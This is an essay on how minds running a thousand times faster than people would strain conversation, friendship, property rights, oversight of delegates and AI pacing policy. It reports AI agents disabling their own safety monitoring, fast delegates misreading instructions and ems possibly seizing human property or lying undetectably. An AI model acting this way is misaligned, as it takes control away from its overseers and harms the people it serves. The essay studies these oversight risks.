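A person and a kilo-em can choose which clock a contract between them uses, but in conversation each has to wait for the other in calendar time. This happens, for example, when a person calls a friend who runs at k = 1,000 and both stay at their own speeds.

| Step | For the person | For the kilo-em |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks a 12-word question | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
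| The kilo-em leaves the usual gap before answering | 0.2 seconds | 3 min 20 s |
| A program plays the kilo-em's answer at human speed | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| The person thinks about it | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Whole exchange | 12.2 seconds | 3 hours 23 minutes |

The kilo-em needs the program because the person couldn't hear its natural voice. A five-second sentence would last five milliseconds, and a voice pitched at 120 hertz would come out at 120,000, about six times the highest frequency people can hear. The kilo-em would probably read the person's words from a transcript. Reading the question takes it about three seconds and speaking the answer takes five, so it spends nearly all of the three hours waiting. If the person promises to think it over and call back tomorrow, the kilo-em waits 2.7 years.

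Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the speed of an interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to talk mostly to each other. Ten kilo-ems can hold a one-hour meeting in 3.6 seconds. If a person joins and does a fair share of the talking, the meeting could take an hour by the clock, or 42 subjective days for each kilo-em. Sandberg sees milder versions of this today when organizations sideline people who answer slowly and when engineers design systems to send few requests to slow components. He also thinks people need to be able to respond meaningfully to each other to have relationships or belong to a society.

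The kilo-em can do other work during those 83 minutes, so a chat with a person takes little effort. But anything that depends on the person's answer has to wait.

### Late replies

People leave little time between turns in conversation. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* describes a study of ten spoken languages in which answers to yes-or-no questions came after 208 milliseconds on average, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer comparison of 24 languages with an average of 59 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, note that people need over 600 milliseconds to prepare speech, so they must plan their answers while the other person is still talking. A kilo-em could hear the whole question, think for three subjective minutes and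 still answer on time.

Even short delays on a line disturb the timing of conversation. *Video Consultations Between Patients and Clinicians* found that people coped with delays of up to about 200 milliseconds, while delays of about 500 milliseconds or more led to silences and interruptions. *Using Linguistic Ethnography to Study Video Consultations* examines one call from both ends. The nurse answered within 200 milliseconds, but the patient heard a long silence and prompted her again. His prompt reached her while she was already speaking. He didn't realize the connection had caused the silence.

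People often blame the other person for such silences. In *Why are you so slow?*, Schoenenberg and colleagues (2014) added delays of up to 1.2 seconds to telephone calls, first among groups of three and then between pairs of strangers. Callers did not rate the line as worse, but at high delays they rated the other person as less attentive, extraverted and conscientious. Friends may be more likely to suspect the line, since they know how fast the other person usually answers.

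A sound delay in conversation seems to weaken people's feeling of belonging together even when they know its cause. In *Conversational Flow Promotes Solidarity*, Koudenburg, Postmes and Gordijn (2013) had 72 students talk in pairs about holidays for five minutes. A one-second delay during the second half lowered this feeling by almost a point on a nine-point scale. In a later experiment, 134 visitors to a job fair talked by video, some of them with a delay of 1.5 seconds. An on-screen warning about connection problems made no significant difference to the feeling of belonging together. However, knowing each other beforehand raised it about four times as much as the delay lowered it.

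Friends and strangers can also experience silence differently. For *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded ten-minute conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. The participants then watched the recordings and rated how connected they had felt at each moment. Around gaps longer than two seconds, strangers felt less connected and friends felt more connected. Friends also had more of these gaps and laughed more often during them.

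These experiments are most useful for small speed differences. At k = 5, an ordinary gap of 0.2 seconds between turns lasts one second for the faster party, and at k = 10 it lasts two. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because the faster party would also hear the slower party's words five or ten times too slowly, and none of the experiments included this. At k = 1,000 the faster party would surely stop treating the exchange as live conversation.

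The person would hear all of a kilo-em's answers on time, including its lies. *Slow lies* (2021) reports 14 experiments in which 7,565 people judged slower answers to be less sincere, in situations from small talk to police interrogations. A quick answer is some evidence of honesty if inventing a lie takes time. But a kilo-em can work on a lie for over three minutes of its own time without leaving an unusual gap, so people who rely on this cue would trust the kilo-em too much.

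### Letters from next door

At k = 1,000, a conversation with a person is more like an exchange of letters. The nearest human experience may be isolation with the communication delays of a trip to Mars. Four volunteers left a simulated Mars base in Houston on October 31, 2026, after 378 days with delays of up to 22 minutes each way, according to NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026). They could reach family and friends only by e-mail, and one of them received more than 4,000 messages, according to Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026). At the longest delay, the volunteers waited 44 minutes for a message to arrive and a reply to come back. A kilo-em waits that long when a person takes 2.6 seconds to answer. The crew also spent two weeks with no outside contact, which is as long as a kilo-em would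 go without its friend while the friend took a 20-minute shower.

Nobody knows much about how such delays affect families. In *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (2025), Karasinski, Landon and colleagues found 15 studies relevant to spaceflight that focused on the effects of delay, and none measured how connected crews felt to their families. Former crew members and researchers told them in interviews that people switch from voice and video to text as delays grow, and write longer but fewer messages over time. Crews missed hearing voices, and they treasured recordings.

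Contact with mission control is better documented. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes a crew of six who spent 120 days in isolation in Moscow. The crew made 320 live calls in the first ten days. After that, messages took five minutes each way for most of the mission. When live calls became possible again for the last ten days, the crew made only 34. This may show that people lose the habit of talking to those they can't reach quickly. But a crew also has more questions at the start of a mission than at the end, and people may behave differently with family than with mission control.

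Bell, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*, surveyed 64 crew members in simulations that lasted from 45 to 240 days. Crew members felt less supported over time, and the decline was greater for support from people outside, including family and friends, than for support from crewmates. The length of the communication delay made no significant difference, so isolation itself may explain most of the decline. But delays never exceeded five minutes, and in some simulations family calls had no delay. In a small experiment on the International Space Station, summarized by Karasinski and colleagues, participants reported lower well-being on tasks with delayed communication.

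Letters are also easier to misread than live talk. *The elementary forms of digital communication* finds that people can never be sure what a late e-mail or text means, and may read a sudden change of pace as anger. If a person usually answers within an hour, a kilo-em is used to waiting six weeks for a reply, but it waits 11 months when the person goes to bed for eight hours.

The Mars simulations leave out the hardest part of a speed difference, which is that the two sides age by different amounts. In the 378-day simulation, the volunteers and their families aged the same amount.

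### A friend who ages 19 years a week

If a person and a kilo-em have dinner every week, the kilo-em lives 19 years between dinners. If it becomes inflexible after 300 subjective years, they can have about 16 dinners before then. The kilo-em could slow down to human speed to enjoy each one properly, but those two hours would be a tiny part of its 19 years, compared with more than 1% of the person's week.

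No one has studied how friends would drift apart under these conditions, but Sandberg writes that people, organizations and software have a "change budget", an amount of change they can absorb without losing their identity. He also writes that gradual change is easier to accept than the same change made at once. The kilo-em may change no faster per subjective year than anyone else, but its friend sees the changes in jumps of 19 years.

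A fast mind could deal with forgetting more easily than with changes in itself. Hanson expects ems to keep audio and video recordings of their lives, so the kilo-em could watch the last dinner before going to the next one. This would remind it of the jokes, but its sense of humor might have changed in the 19 years since.

Marriage would be harder still. If a person and a kilo-em marry at 35, the kilo-em is 117 a month later. Hanson considers a much milder difference, which could arise if employers wanted somewhat more work from ems of one sex than from those of the other. Equal numbers of men and women could still pair up if one partner in each couple ran faster. If a couple married at 30 and ran at speeds of 1,000 and 1,500, the faster partner would be 60 when the slower was 50. Alternatively, one partner could make more use of short-lived spurs, which seems better for the marriage because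 that partner doesn't age while the spurs do the extra work.

Parents and children could miss each other's lives almost entirely. A human parent who slept for eight hours would miss 11 months of a kilo-em child's life. The child would turn 18 within a week, so someone else would have to raise it. A kilo-em parent with a human baby would live through a thousand years before the baby's first birthday, and would probably have grown too inflexible to learn much about raising children by the time the baby could walk.

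In Robert Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980), aliens on a neutron star live about a million times faster than people and die of old age in less than an hour. A human visitor can hardly get to know one of them, let alone become friends, but later generations continue the conversation. The aliens learn from humans at first and soon surpass them. A clan of ems could similarly maintain a friendship with a human by sending a new member whenever the last one grew too old, though the human might feel like the client of a firm.

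### Status and readable faces

Hanson expects faster ems to have higher status, and each common speed to become something like a social class. Faster ems would tend to be richer, win more arguments and hold the important management jobs. When ems of different speeds meet, he expects the faster one to be harder to read. Subordinates might even have to give a boss direct access to their emotional expressions while the boss hid its own.

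The difference in speed alone would give a kilo-em some advantage over a person in conversation. A frown that crosses the person's face in half a second lasts more than eight minutes for the kilo-em, which has time to compare it with recordings of the same face. The person sees only the expression the kilo-em has chosen to show. A kilo-em friend could give up this advantage by slowing to human speed (k = 1) for the evening, but the person would need some way to check its speed.

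The prediction about status is less certain, because among people today a slow reply can be a sign of power. Interviewees in *The elementary forms of digital communication* made allowances for late replies from people in authority, and one complained that students depend on their professors too much to object. A rich person at ordinary speed could keep a kilo-em waiting subjective years for a signature. Status would then depend on money and position rather than speed, though the three may often go together.

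### Slowing down and pausing for others

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), software people run at whatever speeds they can afford. Some of them meet in "Slow Clubs", where everyone slows to the speed of the slowest person present so that they can talk normally. They return to different speeds when they go home. The fastest guests fall furthest behind their usual colleagues. A kilo-em that spent three hours at k = 1 would return to colleagues who had lived 125 days without it.

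Pausing between meetings can stop the drift. A mind that runs at speed ratio k for a fraction 1/k of the time, and pauses for the rest, ages at the same rate as a person. At k = 1,000, it runs for 86 seconds a day. If the kilo-em also spends two hours at k = 1 having dinner with its friend, it can live the other 22 hours of its day in 79 seconds at full speed.

A kilo-em could also pause too much. If it woke only for a two-hour dinner with its friend each week, each dinner would seem to it to begin the moment the last one ended. After about 2,000 dinners, the friend would be 40 years older and the kilo-em less than six months older.

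Pausing saves money as well as the friendship. At the prices used earlier, a kilo-em that runs for 86 seconds a day needs to earn only $2.74 a day instead of $2,740. But it loses the rest of its life at k = 1,000. Its colleagues live 2.7 years each day, so its skills are out of date within a week or two and its friends at that speed are soon too old to work. Making a copy would not solve this if ems can't merge diverged copies, because neither copy would have both the career and the friendship.

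A biological person can't pause in return, so the software friend has to do all the pausing. It may also have to choose between the people it loves. A kilo-em with a human mother and a kilo-em daughter can't age in step with both unless the daughter agrees to pause too. The daughter's friends would then have to pause with her or lose her, and their friends would face the same choice.

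## What happens to people who stay at biological speed

A biological person can't speed up to keep pace with a software friend, though the friend can pause for them. Hanson expects an era of emulations to last a calendar year or two, which is one or two thousand subjective years for emulations running at a thousand times human speed. A biological person who is 40 when the era begins would be 41 or 42 when it ends, with perhaps 40 years still to live.

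### Rich retirees

In Hanson's forecast, people soon lose their jobs. He explains in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that ordinary machines leave people some work because the machines are so unlike us. But ems are so similar to us, he argues, that an em that is better than a person at one job is probably better at nearly all of them.

People as a group would still own the land, shares and patents that the em economy grew from. Hanson expects their share of all wealth to fall while the total they own rises fast. If the economy doubled every month and people's holdings doubled every two months, after a year people would be 64 times richer but own only 1.6% of everything. A person with no savings would have neither wages nor investments, so Hanson advises everyone to get assets or insurance beforehand.

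Hanson expects ems (brain emulations) to rob people about as rarely as workers rob retirees today. Robbing retirees would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on, and many workers have parents or friends who are retired. Hanson calls this only a "reasonable hope". The hope depends on ems keeping many personal ties to people and sharing their institutions.

### Caplan's objections

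Bryan Caplan, who doubts Hanson's forecast of monthly economic doubling, complained in a review for Econlib that Hanson says "vanishingly little" about biological people in his book. In a shorter assessment for Econlib, he estimated that about 2% of the book is about them. He thinks an author who was really neutral about whether ems are conscious would have given biological people about half the book.

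In an exchange on Econlib, Hanson replied that he makes no philosophical claims and that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". Caplan found this bizarre, since people would become fabulously wealthy almost overnight. He asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion and politics. Hanson's reply is reasonable for a period of two years, when few families would have time for more than one or two births. But Caplan's questions matter a great deal for the decades afterward, about which Hanson says he can say little.

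Caplan also rejects the word "marginalized" for people who own so much, arguing that nobody pities General Motors' main shareholders because they don't assemble the cars. In reply to a reader's comment on the review, Hanson pointed out that shareholders have little control over public companies today. A speed difference would reduce that control further, since managers at k = 1,000 would have 58 subjective years to prepare for a meeting called at 21 days' notice.

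The two also disagree about what ems would be like. Caplan expects employers to copy docile, robot-like people and treat the copies as slaves, which would keep biological people in charge. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive. Caplan thinks that if Hanson is right, biological people are in serious danger, because human-like ems would have many chances to turn against them.

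### How long property rights would last

Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing people's property, and calculates a risk of about 40% per calendar year. This implies about 100 generations a year, each lasting only ten subjective years at k = 1,000. If generations last 30 subjective years, the risk is 15% a year, which is still 81% over ten years. Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is not the same as "don't worry". He listed Caplan's three main points as growth, slavery and docility, and did not include this argument.

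A simple formula shows how much speed matters. Suppose property rules last L subjective years on average and are equally likely to collapse in any year. The chance that they survive t calendar years is

e^(−kt/L).

If L is 500 subjective years, the rules have a 94% chance of lasting 30 calendar years in a society at k = 1. At k = 1,000, they last half a calendar year on average, and their chance of lasting 30 calendar years is e^(−60), or about 1 in 10²⁶. To raise that chance to 90%, L would have to be about 285,000 subjective years, roughly as long as our species has existed.

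This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how long property rules would last among ems, and the formula assumes that every upheaval comes from something that speeds up with thought. But some upheavals follow droughts or epidemics, or can't happen until someone builds weapons and moves armies. The table keeps the total risk at human speed at one collapse per 500 years and varies the share that speeds up with the minds.

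| Share of the risk that speeds up | Chance of surviving 2 years at k = 1,000 | Chance of surviving 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.8% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 67% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 96% | 52% |
| None | 99.6% | 94% |

People who stay at biological speed could face anything from near-certain ruin to near-certain safety, depending on what share of the risk speeds up. Nobody has measured that share, but if even a tenth of the risk speeds up, a 30-year retirement becomes very unsafe.

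Old claims may also survive an upheaval, since new rulers may honor them to keep their own property secure. At L = 500 and k = 1,000, people would face about 60 upheavals in 30 years. If each new regime had a 90% chance of honoring old claims, those claims would have a 0.2% chance of surviving all of them. If each had a 99% chance, the claims would have a 55% chance.

Brain emulations (ems) have one good reason to respect the property rights of biological people. A working em expects to retire to a slow speed and live on its savings, so it benefits from a firm rule that fast minds don't rob slow ones. That rule would protect people's property too if it covered them. But ems could limit it to their own retirees, and Caplan expects ems to develop an identity separate from humans within a few em generations.

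Ems might also resent how people had treated them. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The experts expected public support for giving conscious computer systems full civil rights to remain limited in the decade after the first such systems appear. The sample probably overrepresents people who consider the subject important, and the question was about AI systems, not emulations. If ems fared no better, kilo-ems would experience that decade as 10,000 years without full rights, which would give them little reason to respect human property.

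### Losing money without a robbery

People could also lose their wealth to rates and time limits that fast minds considered mild. At k = 1,000, over one calendar year, inflation of 2% per subjective year would multiply prices by about 400 million, and a management fee of 0.1% per subjective year would take 63% of an account. If the law treated accounts as abandoned after five subjective years without contact, a person could lose an account by ignoring it for 44 hours.

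Something similar happened to German savers in 1923, when inflation made cash and bonds worthless while owners of land and factories kept their wealth. Shares would be safer than cash for the same reason, but not entirely safe. If a company paid its staff in new shares, increasing the total by 1% per subjective year, its original owners would hold about 0.005% of it after one calendar year. They might still be richer if the staff's work had made the company valuable enough, but they would have lost their say in how it was run.

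### Decisions people hear about afterward

Today, poor people may have little influence on a decision, but they can usually hear about it as soon as rich people do. If kilo-ems adopt a new commercial standard on Monday and a biological human hears about it on Friday, the ems have had 11 subjective years to sign contracts and write software that depend on it. Biological humans might keep the legal right to overturn the standard, but using it would disrupt a great deal of others' work.

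*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep formal authority, but have no real influence. It calls this loss of influence permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. The speed difference makes recovery harder, because each week of delay gives fast minds another 19 subjective years to build on their decisions.

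People would have more say over things that take months or years to build. Kilo-ems could plan a dam over a weekend, but residents of the valley would see the machinery arrive and have months to object. They would have much less warning of changes in contract law or software.

Some choices could be hard to reverse even with much smaller speedups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century happening ten times faster, with 30 newly independent states forming within a year of the colonial empires breaking up. The paper also warns of a race to claim resources in space, and suggests starting work on the law of such claims before progress accelerates. If fast minds divided those resources first, people might find nothing valuable left to claim.

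### A language that changes in months

Kilo-ems could develop new slang and manners within a human week. After five months, they would have experienced about as much subjective time as separates us from Shakespeare, and after a year, about as much as separates us from the manuscript of *Beowulf*, which English speakers can't read without training. Software could translate for a visitor, but the visitor wouldn't learn from the translation which offers are insulting or which promises people expect each other to keep.

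*Introduction* predicts that minds running at different speeds will develop different cultures, and Hanson expects ems to visit other speeds as exotic travel destinations. These tourists may like the locals without feeling much obligation to them. Kilo-ems that start work when the era begins would retire after about five weeks of calendar time. Their successors might never have lived among people, which would threaten the personal ties that Hanson's hope for people's safety partly depends on. Employers could, however, restart saved copies that remember human life.

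### The speed part of gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any sudden takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and AI could remove that need. The paper compares this to states that fund themselves from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. This part of the argument would hold even if AI thought no faster than people do.

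Speed adds to human disempowerment because AI workers may act too quickly for people to oversee, and markets may move too quickly for people to take part. Culture may also evolve faster once AI systems produce much of it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the machines' decisions, which makes their role harder to restore.

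Faster AI strengthens this incentive. Suppose an AI agent finishes a task in an hour and then waits eight hours for a person to approve it. A rival company that skips the approval works nine times as fast. If both companies' agents become ten times faster, the rival works 81 times as fast as the company that waits. The approval still takes eight hours, but the company that waits for it now loses far more business.

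Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened organize, strike, vote and sometimes fight, and Kulveit and colleagues leave most of this out. But a protest movement that takes six months to organize would reach kilo-ems 500 subjective years after the decision it opposed. Jedlička argues more convincingly that fear of a technology can cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Opposition that starts that early has a much better chance, because it faces only other people, who move at the same speed.

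In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues. He knows of no good solution and finds all the known options horrible. Neither response settles how much speed matters. The loss of bargaining power looks like the deeper problem, and speed mainly reduces the time people have to address it.

### Who kept their property in the past

Pensioners are the most encouraging comparison for people who stay at biological speed. They do little paid work, yet younger people still support them. But pensioners vote, and nearly everyone who supports them expects to grow old, whereas ems (brain emulations) don't expect to become biological.

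Trusts and endowments show that a claim to property can last even if its owner is slow or dead. Merton College, Oxford, has had its endowment since 1264. But Henry VIII closed every monastery in England within about five years, including Fountains Abbey, which was 407 years old when it surrendered in 1539. The colleges survived, perhaps partly because they trained the clergy and officials he needed. This is a worrying precedent for people who stay at biological speed if nobody needs their work.

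Earlier economic changes give mixed evidence. *Introduction* notes that all but one subspecies died out when modern humans emerged, and that Neanderthals contributed only a few percent of our DNA. More people shared in later changes. Many foragers took up farming, and the gains from industry spread well beyond the English cities where it began. Hanson attributes this partly to latecomers getting better at copying the pioneers. He expects the em transition to be less equal, since copies of only a few people would dominate it, and a person who stays biological can't copy the pioneers' speed.

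Even the successful cases cover too little time. At k = 1,000, Merton's record of more than 760 years corresponds to about nine months for people at biological speed. It would cover a 30-year retirement only if the faster society ran at no more than about k = 25. A few religious foundations are older, but a record of 1,500 years would raise that limit only to k = 50. Because these institutions are the ones that survived, they also make such claims look safer than they were.

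## Delegates, speed changes and slowdowns as ways to keep pace

People at biological speed would be safer if they could keep up with decisions that affect them. They could send a faster mind or program as a delegate to act for them. Fast and slow minds could also meet at a common speed, or a rule could make the fast minds slow down.

### Checking a fast delegate

A client has to find out what a delegate has been doing, whether the delegate is an AI agent, a hired emulation or a fast copy of the client. Suppose a delegate at k = 1,000 makes one important decision per subjective day, or 1,000 per calendar day. A client who spends five hours a day checking these decisions, at 15 minutes each, can check 20, or 2% of that day's total.

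| Delegate's speed ratio k | Important decisions per calendar day | Share the client can check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

Each check is also harder than with a slow delegate, because the last decision a fast delegate made yesterday may depend on 2.7 subjective years of earlier decisions that the client never saw.

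If the client insisted on approving every decision in advance, the delegate could make only 20 a day, no more than a delegate at k = 20 could make. Sandberg describes a similar problem for drone pilots. As the rest of the system gets faster, the pilot becomes its slowest part, but making a morally responsible decision takes time. The pilot gets the blame for poor performance and for questionable decisions.

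Checking at random gives the client a 2% chance of catching any particular mistake, so the client finds one mistake in 50 on average. That may be enough to reveal carelessness, but a single theft would go unnoticed 98% of the time. To deter theft, the penalty would have to be about 50 times the gain. Checking the largest decisions first helps, as long as the client also checks a few small ones in case the delegate has split up a large payment.

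A client can settle many decisions in advance with standing instructions, but a delegate may apply them to things the client never had in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI described two AI agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A delegate at k = 1,000 could act on such a misreading for years of its own time before the client's next daily check.

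Spending limits work better when they are set per calendar day rather than per decision. A limit of $100 per decision would let the delegate spend $100,000 a day, whereas a limit of $1,000 per calendar day caps the loss between daily checks at $1,000, however fast the delegate runs. But a delegate that spends its whole limit in the morning could then be without money for more than a subjective year. A spending limit also doesn't restrict what the delegate promises or which secrets it gives away.

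Other fast delegates could check every decision. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily decisions are bad and each checker misses a tenth of the bad ones. One checker lets five through a day, and three independent checkers let one through every 20 days. But if all the checkers share a blind spot that covers 2% of the bad decisions, one bad decision still gets through every day, however many checkers the client adds. Copies of the same mind would probably share many blind spots, so the client should hire checkers that differ from the delegate and from each other.

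### Code review after output doubled

Software companies already have a mild version of this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured in completed pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21 pull requests to 44.

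More developers were also contributing, so the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed the change | about 19% | about 84% |

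Since the total more than tripled, these shares imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, so quality did not visibly suffer, and AI review may have been good enough for much of this work. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss other defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Human review declined when output per person had only doubled, so it would be unlikely to continue if output rose a thousandfold.

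Code from people who run many AI agents at once seems to get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations. A second person reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from operators of agent fleets. These operators' review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the gap.

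AI can also help reviewers decide which parts of a change to examine. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used it this way. But 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid, which is extra work. The study found no support for the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume. Reviewers who examine only the parts an AI tool selects will miss any problems in the rest of the change.

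### Delegates that outgrow their clients

A delegate at k = 1,000 would drift away from its client much as a kilo-em friend would. If the client spends four months at a research station without contact, the delegate lives through more than 300 years and has probably become too inflexible for the job. Even a fast copy of the client, starting with the same memories and aims, is 19 years older after a week and has its own friends and perhaps its own plans for the money.

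The client can limit this drift by restarting the delegate every calendar day from the same saved copy. But each delegate leaves notes for the next, and after a year of handovers those notes might contain many errors. The client could instead let the delegate keep its memories, but regularly wake a copy saved on its first day and ask whether that copy agrees with the delegate's decisions.

At the prices used earlier, few people could afford to employ a delegate at k = 1,000 all year. An hour costs $114 and provides 42 subjective days of work, which might be enough for a lawsuit or an important negotiation.

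Some agreements have to be made before capable delegates exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China, which might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could agree to share while neither knew who would win the race to superintelligence. Afterward, the winner would have little reason to share, and even an excellent delegate for the loser might have nothing to offer in return.

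### Changing speed for a meeting

Emulations can keep pace more simply by moving the slower one to faster hardware. If an em at k = 1 joins a kilo-em for a subjective hour at k = 1,000, the meeting takes 3.6 calendar seconds and costs the visitor about 11 cents in computing. The visitor could also spend a subjective month reading beforehand, which would take about 44 calendar minutes and cost about $83. If the kilo-em slowed to k = 1 instead, its colleagues would live through 42 days during the hour.

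Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, warns that changing hardware could cause substantial delays. If sending the visitor's mind takes ten seconds, the kilo-em experiences a wait of almost three hours before a one-hour meeting. For regular meetings, the fast computer could store most of the visitor's mind in advance and receive only the changes.

An em might not have to move to different hardware for small speed changes. Hanson suggests that brief speedups might be cheap if the hardware can absorb the extra heat. Suppose an em's computer contains a kilogram of silicon and gives off 20 watts, and that running twice as fast doubles the heat. The extra 20 watts would take about 17 minutes to warm the silicon by 30 degrees Celsius, so the em could hold a short meeting without more cooling. A thousandfold speedup would need different processors.

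Visiting someone else's computer is risky, because its owner could copy the visitor, read its memories or refuse to let it leave. Two rivals would probably want to meet on hardware that a third party controls.

Biological people can't use faster hardware, since their nerve signals depend on chemical processes that they can't speed up a thousandfold. Unless they become emulations, they can only ask the fast party to slow down or to pause while they think. In a negotiation, they would need to know that the fast party had no faster adviser. If a kilo-em slowed to human speed but consulted a copy still running at k = 1,000, each five-second pause would give the copy 83 minutes to work on the reply.

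A shared forum could make everyone run at the same speed. The table shows how much kilo-ems would lose by attending a session that feels eight hours long to its participants.

| Speed of the forum | Calendar length of the session | Time their colleagues live through | Who can attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 8 hours | 333 days | Ems and biological people |
| k = 30 | 16 minutes | 11 days | Ems only |
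| k = 1,000 | 29 seconds | 8 hours | Ems only |

A forum that biological people can attend is by far the most burdensome for kilo-ems, so they would have good reason to settle matters among themselves and use it only to announce the results. The law could require certain decisions to be made there, but it couldn't easily stop kilo-ems from agreeing on their votes beforehand.

### Waiting periods and speed caps

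In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the treelike creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He recalls how hard the Hobbits find it to rouse Treebeard against an army that is cutting down the forest. If political institutions can't be sped up, the remaining choice is to slow AI down.

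A waiting period sets a minimum calendar time between two steps, as a market's speed bump does over a much shorter interval. A speed cap limits k. In the earlier example, a cap of k = 20 would let the client check all of a delegate's decisions. But a firm could obey the cap and run 50 delegates at k = 20, which together would again make 1,000 decisions a day. A cap therefore keeps review possible only if the law also limits how many delegates each person supervises.

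Slowing down can reduce some risks but increase others. Sandberg distinguishes *transition risks*, which come from a change such as the invention of a powerful technology, from *state risks*, which last as long as a dangerous situation does. More time to prepare can make a transition safer. But if nuclear war is possible every year until some new invention prevents it, delaying the invention makes war more likely.

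### Pacing AI development in 2026

Recent proposals to slow AI mostly concern how quickly new models improve, not how fast a model thinks. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that it could be slowed if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

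In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law that would limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

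Research would continue during the wait with people and older models. If the new model would make research s times as fast as it is without it, a wait of W days delays progress by

W × (1 − 1/s).

A 90-day wait delays progress by 18 days if the new model would speed research up by 25%, by 45 days if it would double the speed, and by 81 days if it would increase the speed tenfold. The rule therefore causes the longest delay when the next step would be fastest, which is a point in its favor.

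Several critics think the rule would still achieve too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. This estimate is very uncertain and rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research soon and negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

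Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI were six model generations from escaping human control, these waits would add at most 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems whatever its competitors do.

Some critics think the proposal goes too far. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that the plan relies on a regulator nobody has made trustworthy and that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Governments were also unenthusiastic in September. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold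 China back.

### Verification and the gain from cheating

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet gain by going ahead whatever the others do. A company that secretly skipped three 90-day waits, each before a model that doubled its research speed, would gain 135 days. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a gain of that size could be enough to take the lead.

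The gain would be much larger among emulations. Under a cap of k = 20, a group that secretly ran at k = 1,000 would do 50 years of thinking for every year its rivals did. If inspectors came once a month, the group might have 82 subjective years before being caught, compared with 20 months for everyone else.

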